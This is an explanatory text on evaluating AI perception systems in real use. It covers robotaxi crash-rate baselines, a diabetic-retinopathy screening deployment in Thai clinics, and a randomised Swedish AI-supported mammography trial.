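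The human crash rate is harder to measure than the driverless one because many human drivers never call the police, while companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this means dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. If a driverless car has 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected human rate, it still has 71% fewer than the uncorrected one, so the correction cannot account for a difference of that size.

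Researchers also disagree about which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic braking. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a regulator who wants an automated car to match a competent, careful driver needs a stricter one. Because a robotaxi company chooses where and when to operate, researchers must match the weather, time of day and streets as well as the city.

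### Why a low crash rate does not validate the detector

A crash rate reflects the behavior of the whole vehicle and the road users around it. If the camera's detector misses a cyclist, a crash may still be avoided because the lidar detects her, the planner is already slowing for a junction, or she brakes. A crash can also happen without a detector error. NHTSA is investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. No detector could have seen the child through the SUV, although investigators may still ask whether the car should have been going more slowly.

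The overall crash rate, like a detector's average recall, can hide very poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a car has 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers almost everywhere, but 50 times as many in one condition that accounts for 0.1% of its mileage. Its overall rate is 0.15 + 0.001 × 50, or about 0.20 of the human rate, which would be reported as an 80% reduction.

None of the 16 known collisions with gates and chains in Waymo's recalls would appear in an injury rate, because nobody was hurt. The 56.7 million miles also end before the software release that caused the school-bus failure and before the floods and freeway closures of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how later versions handle those situations.

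The fleet comparison still matters because it measures harm directly. A safety case predicts harm from assumptions about miss rates, braking and other people's behaviour, and data from tens of millions of miles on public roads can show that the prediction was far too optimistic. Road data also include situations that no test engineer thought of. A high injury rate would refute a claim that the car is safer than human drivers, however well its detector scored. A low rate supports that claim for the same software, roads and conditions, but engineers still need separate evidence for each requirement on the detector.

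### A retinal screening system in Thai clinics

Perception functions are easier to study in use in medical imaging, because researchers can follow each patient. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It had matched specialists in earlier tests on stored images.

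Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected images they could read themselves. Patients without a result might have to travel to a specialist at another hospital. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads.

Rejecting blurred images is sensible for a runtime monitor. The mistake was to assume that clinics would produce images like those in the test set. Accuracy on gradable images could not reveal this, because it excludes rejected images. Suppose a system finds 90% of cases among the images it accepts and rejects 21% of patients, whether or not they have the disease. It then finds 71% of all cases, unless someone examines the rejected patients. The developers could have estimated the rejection rate well by spending a few days taking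 photographs in the clinics, using the clinics' own cameras and lighting.

### What randomising the workflow adds

A Swedish trial of breast screening tested the complete workflow on about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

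Some missed cancers became apparent later, when women received a diagnosis before their next screening. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*, report these results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
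| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms, and interim results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused symptoms, so the evidence that the new workflow prevents harm is weaker than the evidence that it finds more cancers.

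The trial's results include any effect of radiologists trusting a wrong mark, overlooking an unmarked cancer or reading less carefully when the software gave a low score. A test on stored mammograms could have shown only how well the software ranks images. Random assignment also makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured, so the researchers did not need to construct a human baseline from police records or correct it for location.

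A taxi company could, in principle, randomly assign ride requests to human drivers and driverless cars, but it would need roughly 180 million trips to record about as many outcomes as the Swedish trial. In the Swedish group without AI, about 6.7 women in 1,000 had a cancer that the trial could count. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four in every million five-mile trips would lead to a reported injury. Injuries are therefore about 1,700 times rarer per trip than cancers were per woman, so the taxi trial would need about 1,700 times as many trips as the Swedish trial had women.

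The software would probably change many times during such a trial, so each result would apply to a mixture of versions. The trial would also expose pedestrians and other drivers to the risk without their consent. Randomly assigned trips could still give useful results for frequent events such as hard braking, but those results would not establish the injury rate.

Researchers can also count cancers that mammography screening missed, because doctors eventually diagnose those that cause symptoms. Driving has no equivalent way to find errors. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, nobody may ever learn of it.
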